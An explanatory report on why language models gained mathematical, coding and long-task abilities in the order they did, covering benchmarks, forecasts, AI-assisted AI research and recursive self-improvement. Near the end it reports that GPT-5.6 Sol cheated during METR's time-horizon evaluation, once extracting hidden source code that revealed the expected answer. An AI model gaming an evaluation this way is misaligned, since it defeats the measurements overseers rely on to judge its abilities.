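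Fluent text came first partly because pretraining rewards a model very little for learning addition. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits. The model predicts each token in turn and receives a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct token. Suppose one token in a thousand is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that can add gives the right digit a probability near 1, so its penalty is almost zero. A model that guesses among ten digits gives it 0.1, and its penalty is −ln 0.1, or 2.3. Averaged over the thousand tokens, being unable to add adds only 0.0023 to the penalty per token, out of a typical total of about 2. Better grammar or general knowledge lowers the penalty in nearly every sentence, so training improves those first.

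Fluent text was also easier to produce because many different words can acceptably continue a sentence, whereas a sum has only one right answer and a single wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong.

Tokens make the problem worse. The software that prepares text for GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78. Both numbers start with the token 123, but it stands for 1.23 million in one and 12.3 million in the other. People put commas in from the right, which avoids this. *Tokenization counts* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on adding numbers of seven to nine digits, and both were more accurate when separators forced grouping from the right.

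Splitting numbers into single digits also helped, but only when the model was trained to do it. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) reports that GPT-2, a much smaller model than GPT-3, became highly accurate on four- and five-digit problems after being trained to break numbers into digits before calculating. The same network trained without this step did very poorly. GPT-3's results got worse when it was shown examples of the method without being trained on it.

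Carrying is another difficulty in arithmetic. The sum of 4567 and 5432 is 9999, but the sum of 4567 and 5433 is 10000, so changing the last digit of one number can change every digit of the answer. Schoolchildren start from the right for this reason, but a language model writes from the left, so it has to work out all the carries before it produces the first digit. It also has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can do before each token.

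*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) found that some small models, given 592 × 392, confidently predicted that the answer starts with 2, although this isn't obvious from the problem. They were much less reliable on the last digit, which needs only 2 × 2. They had apparently learned to estimate the size of the answer, which is roughly 600 × 400, without learning how to calculate it.

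### How errors build up

A calculation with many steps can fail even if each step is quite reliable. If every step has the same chance *p* of going wrong, and mistakes are independent and never corrected, the chance of getting through *n* steps is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

At 99 per cent accuracy per step, 20 steps succeed 82 per cent of the time and 100 steps only 37 per cent.

*Faith and Fate* (2023) proves a version of this for long multiplication. The proof assumes that a model adds up the rows perfectly but has some fixed chance of error in each row. Mistakes might cancel out, but this becomes less likely as the numbers get longer, so the chance of a wrong answer approaches 100 per cent. In the paper's experiments, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 per cent of the time and two four-digit numbers about 4 per cent. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplication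 problems. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on but still failed on larger ones.

The weakness outlasted GPT-4. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave several models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 100 additions at every length from one digit to a hundred. Every model that worked without running code became much less accurate as the numbers grew. Two kinds of mistake explained 92.4 per cent of Gemini's errors, 87.9 per cent of Claude's and 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's:

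- Misalignment. The model added the numbers as if one of them had shifted a few places to the left or right. GPT-5, which mostly made this mistake, did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, so that they divided evenly into tokens.
- Borderline carries. The model carried a one when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when it added up to 10.

Errors on borderline carries were roughly independent of each other, as the formula assumes. About 19 per cent of columns in a random addition sum to exactly 9 or 10, so adding two hundred-digit numbers involves about nineteen of these borderline columns. A model that gets each one right 99 per cent of the time would get all of them right 83 per cent of the time.

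Bie and colleagues compare the models unfavourably with kindergartners, which is a little harsh. Their prompt asked for only the answer, and few adults could add two fifty-digit numbers in their head and recite the result starting with the leftmost digit. They also tried other wordings, but none helped significantly. They tested models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Yann LeCun has used the same formula to argue that long answers from language models are bound to go wrong. The formula is correct, but its assumptions, including that mistakes go uncorrected, need not hold. If a model rereads its work and repairs nine mistakes in ten, the error rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent per step, and the chance of getting all 100 steps right rises from about 37 per cent to 90 per cent. Most of the models' later progress in mathematics came from making steps easier or catching mistakes.

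### Writing out the steps and calling a calculator

The easiest improvement was to have the model write its working before its answer. The model reads each token it has written when producing the next, so it can split a calculation too long for the network's layers into a series of short ones. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). When they included written-out reasoning in the prompt's examples, the score of Google's model PaLM on primary-school word problems rose from 18 to 57 per cent. The model had not changed, so it must already have been able to do many of the steps.

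Developers also connected models to calculators and programming languages. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did far better than the others in the addition test, because it usually wrote a short program that did the addition by conventional computation. It failed when it skipped the program or miscopied the result.

In 2023 GPT-4 with a code interpreter reached 84.3 per cent on MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems, but people disagreed about whether this should count as mathematical ability. Commenters on *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) argued over whether the score was valid. One pointed out that the human comparison group had no calculators, and that a short script can solve some contest problems by trying a thousand possible answers. That is a fair complaint about the contest, but mathematicians use computers too, and a calculator can't determine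 which quantity is worth calculating.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Published mathematics usually leaves out the false starts, so a model trained to imitate it sees few examples of someone noticing a mistake and backtracking. From 2024, developers got around this by training models on the models' own attempts, using verifiable rewards, which a program can compute by checking the answer. Mathematics suits this method because it has many problems with known answers.

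DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a recipe in January 2025 with its model R1. The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then measures how far each reward is from the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in right solutions more likely and those in wrong ones less likely, without anyone having to show the model how to reason. An experimental version trained only this way after pretraining went from 15.6 to 71 per cent accuracy on a hard American school competition. Its solutions also grew longer, and it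 went back over earlier steps more often.

If all sixteen attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. That is a large part of why fluency came first. Pretraining on text produced models that could read a problem and occasionally find a solution, and reinforcement learning then trained them to do so routinely.

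Checking only the final answer can miss bad reasoning, and it doesn't work for proofs, which have no final answer to check. Formal proof checkers offer one way around this. In a language such as Lean, a person or program can write a proof precisely enough for a small piece of software to confirm that every step follows from the rules. Google DeepMind used Lean to train AlphaProof, which attempted the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems alongside a geometry program. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. However, people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

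### Gold medals and open problems

Shortly before the 2025 Olympiad, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that no AI system had yet reached a gold-medal score. Days later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison (2025) quotes Alexander Wei of OpenAI, who said the company's model worked under the same time limits as the contestants, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved five of the six problems, for 35 points, the same score as Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think.

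The Olympiad's coordinators marked Google's solutions, while OpenAI hired three former medallists to mark its own. OpenAI also published its proofs, so anyone with the training could check them.

Verifiable rewards explain the jump on problems with numerical answers better than the jump on proofs. Wei said at the time that proofs several pages long are hard to verify, and that OpenAI's IMO team had needed to go beyond simple checkable rewards. According to *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a podcast page from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, three people did the work in about two months using general-purpose reinforcement learning. DeepSeekMath-V2, which later did well on the Putnam competition, got its rewards from a second language model trained to grade proofs.

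Bie and colleagues describe how, by early 2026, mathematicians from graduate students to Fields Medal winners were using language models on open problems. Claims to have solved such problems need more checking than contest results because there is no known answer to compare them with. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had done something useful by finding existing papers he had missed, but it had not discovered new solutions.

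A claim from January 2026 held up better. GPT-5.2 produced a proof for number 728 on Bloom's list, and Aristotle, a program from the company Harmonic, wrote it out in Lean. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously and that the result was new as far as anyone knew. But Erdős's wording was ambiguous, and people had to work out what he had meant. A proof checker can establish that a proof is valid for the statement it receives, but not that this is the statement mathematicians cared about or that nobody had proved it before.

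### What forecasters expected

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley whose group had helped create the MATH benchmark, paid forecasters to predict the best scores on it. The record was then 6.9 per cent. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022, 21 by 2023, 31 by 2024 and 52 by 2025. Steinhardt was surprised by how fast they expected scores to rise. Someone had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because its problems were so far beyond any model.

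Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, scored 50.3 per cent in June 2022. The forecasters had expected it to take three years longer to reach nearly that score. Their forecast for recognising actions in videos was only slightly too low (73 per cent forecast, 75.3 achieved), and their forecast for correctly classifying images altered to fool a classifier was too high (70.4 forecast, 66.6 achieved).

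Forecasts improved once there was a trend to follow. Steinhardt made his own prediction for June 2023 after seeing Minerva's score. The result, 69.6 per cent, fell near the middle of his range. He attributed part of the gain to training on step-by-step solutions. He had mostly listed the right sources of progress, but had forgotten that bigger models would also learn from more data.

People disagreed more explicitly about the Olympiad. In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, argued about how predictable progress would be and looked for a question they disagreed on. Christiano set out their forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The table compares these with figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, which covers a 2022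 contest between subject experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction.

| Forecaster | Chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | At least 16% |
| Experts in the tournament | 8.6% |
| Christiano | 8% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2.3% |

Christiano later conceded the bet, according to a comment on his post. Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability Christiano did, which earned him log₂(16/8), or one bit of credit. If no machine had won gold, Christiano would have earned log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. One result is weak evidence of whose general view of AI is better, and Christiano said that neither of them had thought about the bet very carefully.

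Christiano pictured a specialised theorem prover that could solve geometry problems and some inequalities by lengthy calculation, and might win gold if the other problems happened to be easy. He gave only a 4 per cent chance that a machine would solve the hardest problem in any of the four years, and by his definition none did. AlphaProof solved problem 6 in 2024, but under his rule problem 3 was the hardest that year, and both gold-medal systems failed on problem 6 in 2025. His low probability for gold was a worse forecast, partly because he expected a different kind of machine to win it.

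The tournament's participants also underestimated progress on MATH. Superforecasters gave the outcome that occurred a probability of 9.3 per cent, and experts gave it 21.4 per cent. Both groups expected far more progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air than there was, so they weren't cautious about technology in general.

### Why the forecasts missed in both directions

AI gained mathematical ability decades later than Simon and Newell had predicted but, judging by the Putnam competition, decades earlier than the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected.

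The Logic Theorist's rules of thumb were good enough for the short proofs at the start of *Principia Mathematica*, but longer proofs are far harder to find. With ten possible moves at every step, there are 100,000 candidates for a five-step proof and 10³⁰ for a thirty-step proof. Mathematicians develop a much richer sense of which ideas look promising through years of reading and practice, but nobody could write it down as rules. The forecasters of the 1950s underestimated how much of this knowledge a program would need.

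Arithmetic and proof are less closely connected in a language model than in a person. A short proof may need one good idea and little calculation, and a model can learn to recognise good ideas from text. Once models could do this to some extent, automatic checking let them practise on a huge scale. In the 2010s most AI researchers knew how hard it was to program a sense for good ideas, and the neural networks of the time showed little sign of learning it. A model that got four-digit sums wrong also seemed very far from the Olympiad, since every human mathematician had mastered arithmetic before proof.

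About two months before they answered the 2016 survey, researchers had seen AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol with a similar combination: a learned ability to recognize promising moves, a search through possible continuations, and an unambiguous result at the end of each game. But Go has fixed rules and a small board, and AlphaGo had trained only to play Go. Few people expected a program to acquire a comparable ability in mathematics by learning to predict text.

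## Why did software engineering come early, and how far does it automate AI research?

A program is text that a machine can run and check, so language models learned to write programs for some of the same reasons they learned to prove theorems. Few people had expected this. In the 2010s governments and charities urged children to learn to code because they considered programming safe, skilled work. Frey and Osborne estimated a 4 per cent chance that the work of application software developers could be automated, the same as for writers.

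AI researchers thought their own occupation was safer still. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do certain jobs better and more cheaply than people. For the job of AI researcher, the median answer was 80 years (2096) among respondents who had been undergraduates in Europe, 109 years for Asia and about 124 years (2140) for North America. In the same table, none of the figures for shop assistants, truck drivers and surgeons is above 47 years, although the labels for those three jobs seem to be mixed up, because they contradict the rest of the paper.

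Respondents to the same survey expected AI to write simple Python programs in only about eight years. They evidently saw a gap of at least seventy years between writing a sorting routine and doing AI research. Half of them also thought the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better and better successors, was unlikely to be broadly correct.

### Why code suited language models

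Programmers had already published an enormous amount of code, mostly on the website GitHub, for reasons unrelated to AI. Much of it came with comments, instructions and discussions of bugs in ordinary English. Pretraining data therefore often included both code and descriptions of what people wanted it to do.

Programmers also write tests, small programs that run a piece of code on sample inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. These tests gave AI developers a ready-made verifiable reward for reinforcement learning, like the known answers to mathematics problems. A program that crashes produces an error message, which often shows the model where to look.

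Nearly everything a programmer works with is text, including files, commands and error messages, so a model can act on a computer by writing. Programming also does well by Turing's 1948 standard because it needs almost no contact with the outside world.

Failed attempts cost very little, because a computer can delete a bad program and start again, while a robot that drops a plate has broken it. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

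1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that succeeds on 20 per cent of attempts would have an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten, and running the tests can show which attempt worked.

Finally, the people who build language models are programmers, so they can judge a model's code quickly, run into its faults every day, and benefit directly when it improves. This affects which capabilities companies work on first, regardless of how difficult the task is.

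Software engineering had these advantages all at once, so it is hard to say how much each one mattered. Law offers a partial comparison. It also has plenty of published text and requires no physical work, but no program can test a contract. Narayanan still considered expert legal reasoning unsolved in January 2026, which suggests that automatic checking mattered more than the supply of text.

### From Codex to SWE-bench

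In 2021, OpenAI announced Codex, a language model with extra training on public Python code, and wrote HumanEval to test it. HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 short problems. Each problem describes what a function should do, and a program tests the model's answer. Codex solved 28.8 per cent of the problems at the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none.

Codex found a correct answer to about 70 per cent of the problems when it had 100 attempts at each. If each attempt had had a 28.8 per cent chance of success on every problem, 100 independent attempts would almost always have been enough. So there must have been many problems that it could hardly ever solve.

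HumanEval problems take a few lines of code, but most professional programming means changing large programs that other people wrote. Carlos Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench (2023) to test this, using 2,294 real problems from twelve Python projects on GitHub. The model receives a user's report of a fault and a copy of the project from before anyone fixed the fault. It has to change the code so that the failing tests pass, without breaking anything else. In 2024 OpenAI asked professional programmers to remove unclear or unfair problems, and published the remaining 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

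| Date | Model | Benchmark | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Codex | HumanEval | 28.8% |
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | SWE-bench | 2.0% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% |

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

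The faulty tests lower scores, while remembering the published fixes raises them. The faulty tests affect about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 per cent. A model that solved every problem correctly, but never in the specific way those tests require, would score about 84 per cent. The best scores were close to that by late 2025, so any further gains might have come from remembering the published fixes.

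As a replacement, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer tasks from the data company Scale AI, but it did not last long as a measure either. Benchmarks of this kind are prone to the same faults. Programmers usually wrote the tests to check their own fixes, so the tests may reject a different fix that is just as good. Any problem taken from a public project may also end up in a model's training text.

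### Does AI make programmers faster?

In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested how AI affected the speed of experienced software developers. It recruited sixteen of them to do 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

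The trial was small, and these developers already knew their code so well that they could learn little from AI. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026. But the trial showed that programmers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

METR (2026) then collected new data on developers using newer AI tools. Developers from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less, though the margin of error for both estimates included no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks they most wanted AI to help with.

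Finishing a task sooner may also create work later. Hao He and colleagues (2026) compared open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with similar projects that had not. The adopters produced much more code at first, but the gain faded after about two months. Their code remained more complicated and triggered more warnings from quality-checking programs. Developers chose whether their projects used Cursor, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial.

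### Why faster coding need not mean much faster research

If AI speeds up AI research, it can create a feedback loop in which each better system helps produce the next one sooner. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system builds its successor with no human help.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six kinds of work: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running the experiments, analysing the results, and communicating them. Code is most of the third kind and a tool for several others. The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave the standard argument in 1967 for why speeding up one part of a process has limited effect. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by:

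1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If coding is 40 per cent of the work and becomes ten times faster, the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.04), or 1.56. Even if coding took no time, the remaining 60 per cent would limit the speedup to a factor of 1.67.

| Coding's share of the work | Coding ten times faster | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.67 |
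| 80% | 3.57 | 5.00 |

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produced more code, people at Anthropic could not review it fast enough, and review became the bottleneck.

Amdahl's formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. If code becomes much easier to write, they can also try ideas that used to take too much coding effort, so the real gain could exceed the formula's limit. But most AI ideas need experiments, which use computing power that faster coding does not supply.

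### What the AI companies report

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest measure to collect. Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and said a year later that the share was nearly half, with engineers reviewing the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of merged code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

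These figures show how widely programmers use the tools, but they are weak evidence of how much faster programmers work. A model that writes ten lines where a person would have written three raises its share of the code without getting more done. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers were each producing eight times as much code as before, but that the real gain was unclear.

Anthropic therefore tried to measure AI's role in research more broadly. Its index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, with no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, Claude "leads". Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that this means Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026,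 up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

The Chinese news site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories, some broader than others. Claude then investigated how people and AI had done each kind of work, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

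The rapid rise from February is harder to dismiss than the exact figure, although Anthropic's own models did the rating and might overrate their contribution. Leading a quarter of the work is also different from contributing a quarter of the progress, since the remaining tasks may be the ones that limit the overall pace.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' work for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand over and does not mean each agent-day replaces a researcher's day.

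In OpenAI's data, agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still chose which ideas to pursue. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a great deal.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of labour in about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at Anthropic spent about 80 per cent of their sessions waiting for a person to respond. The share of AI sessions spent on setting up and supervising AI rose from 10 to 22 per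 cent between autumn 2025 and spring 2026.

### Can AI do the research itself?

Claude has done very well on research problems with a clear score. The Next Web describes an experiment in which two human researchers closed 23 per cent of a performance gap, and Claude agents closed 97 per cent. The problem was how to train a strong model using the less reliable answers of a weaker one. The score was:

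share of gap closed = (result − weak model's performance) ÷ (strong model's best performance − weak model's performance)

Because a program could calculate this score, the agents could try many ideas and keep the ones that worked.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested research without such a score. It gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome. Two cases cannot establish a general limit, and authors may prefer their own approach, but the agents failed at the part of research that coding benchmarks leave out.

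Researchers call this missing ability research taste, the judgement to choose problems worth solving and to recognise a promising result. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* says that, in Anthropic's account, taste is the main advantage humans still have. Taste is hard to train because the reward comes late. It may take months to find out whether a research project was worth doing, while a test can reject a faulty program in seconds.

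### How much has progress sped up?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the question so far. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. It compared how fast Anthropic's models' scores had risen before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale.

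The rate was 1.9 times as high after that date, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered other evidence and estimated a ratio of about 2, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI.

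This is better evidence than staff opinion or shares of code, because it measures the models the research produced. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The index also favours tasks with clear answers, where AI-assisted research may make the fastest progress.

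Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence either. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the material METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. In his statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know how much.

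Capabilities can also accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. The shift to reasoning models began in 2024, so METR's earlier comparison period already includes much of it. But another training method could produce a similar jump, and METR thought factors other than AI assistance had mattered more in late 2025.

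Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, and its 2025 trial gives good reason to doubt them.

The two figures could still both be right. By Amdahl's formula, making 55 per cent of the work twelve times faster doubles the speed of the whole. A researcher could accurately report a huge gain on the tasks given to Claude while the company gained far less.

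### Can the loop sustain itself?

Doubling the pace of progress once is different from starting a process that keeps accelerating. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out the condition for the second. Their model follows algorithmic efficiency, which rises when researchers find a way to reach the same capability with less computing power. Two effects determine whether its growth speeds up:

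- Past discoveries affect the next ones. They can provide better tools, but they also use up the easy ideas.
- Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps researchers find further improvements.

The model measures each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. With computing power and human labour held fixed, growth keeps accelerating if:

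effect of past discoveries + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on new discoveries) > 1

Suppose, for illustration, that the first effect is 0.4. If both links in the second loop are 0.6, their product is 0.36 and the total is 0.76. AI then helps research, but each improvement still makes less difference to the rate of growth than the one before, and progress slows unless the company adds people or chips. If both links rise to 0.8, the total is 1.04 and growth accelerates by itself. Because the links multiply, one weak link is enough to keep their product low, and a shortage of human judgement, data or computing power for experiments could weaken one link just as the other improves.

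Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that this condition holds if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. The recent gain appears to be about 9 per cent per point. Over ten points, productivity would grow by a factor of 2.4 at 9 per cent, compared with 4.0 at 15 per cent. On these numbers the loop was not yet sustaining itself, although Cunningham and colleagues think it was getting stronger.

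The 9 per cent figure comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and METR's trial suggests that such reports can be too high. The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. The calculation is most useful for showing what companies would need to measure, such as how much they spend on experiments and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

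In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi suggests that a simple extrapolation of METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. If he is right, the early arrival of coding mattered more than any other event in the record, because coding skill speeds up progress on all the other capabilities. METR saw no clear obstacle to further acceleration over the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. Thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single jump in capability and no change in the overall rate of progress, so his reading relies heavily on unreleased models.

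On the slower reading, AI is taking over the engineering work in research, but taste, experiments and computing power remain the real limits, as they always were. This better fits the evidence on what agents do in late 2026, since people still choose the questions and agents have done badly at open-ended research. It explains less well why progress at Anthropic seems to have doubled, because removing the engineering work should have made much less difference if it had never been a serious limit.

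The slower reading is therefore right only if the remaining bottlenecks become more important from here on, as Amdahl's formula predicts if AI does not get much better at the rest of the work. OpenAI expects AI to get much better at it, and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That is 68 years before the earliest of the three medians in the 2016 survey, but OpenAI's researcher would work under human supervision, while the survey forecasts were for machines that could do the whole job better and more cheaply than a person.

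## Why did knowledge and conversation come before reliable long tasks?

An automated AI researcher would have to pursue a goal for weeks, through many dependent steps, without human correction. Researchers call this ability long-horizon agency, and language models gained it much later than knowledge. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, correctly answered 86 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 school, university and professional subjects. Yet nobody could rely on it to finish an hour of office work alone. In WebArena, a benchmark from the same year, agents attempted chores such as looking up an old order on copies of real websites. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14 per cent of them, while people completed 78 per cent.

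Many researchers had expected goal-seeking agents to come before systems with broad knowledge, because the most impressive programs of the 2010s, such as AlphaGo, excelled at pursuing one goal but had no knowledge of anything else.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, METR, 2025) introduced the measure. The human time indicates how difficult a task is, and an agent that can do a two-hour task usually finishes it in much less than two hours.

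METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates the time a task takes people. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and computer security, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

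An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter task length at which that chance is 0.8.

A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. The horizon is measured almost entirely on software, machine learning and security tasks, all of which can be scored automatically. METR also gives its human testers no more background than it gives the agents, so they work at the speed of a new freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would often be much faster.

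### From four minutes to a working week

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The figures up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, and most estimates stayed within their earlier margins of error. In March it corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a mathematical penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following a few data points too closely. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about fourteen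 and a half hours to twelve.

METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't to estimate the model's time horizon. In February 2026, METR acknowledged that most of the tasks behind the original estimates had taken people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, and the confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable with its existing tasks.

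The time horizon that METR (2026) measured for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts. METR began measuring the model in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, added much longer tasks in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the best models could now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. But most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates, presumably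 because paying several experts to spend a week or more on each task is expensive.

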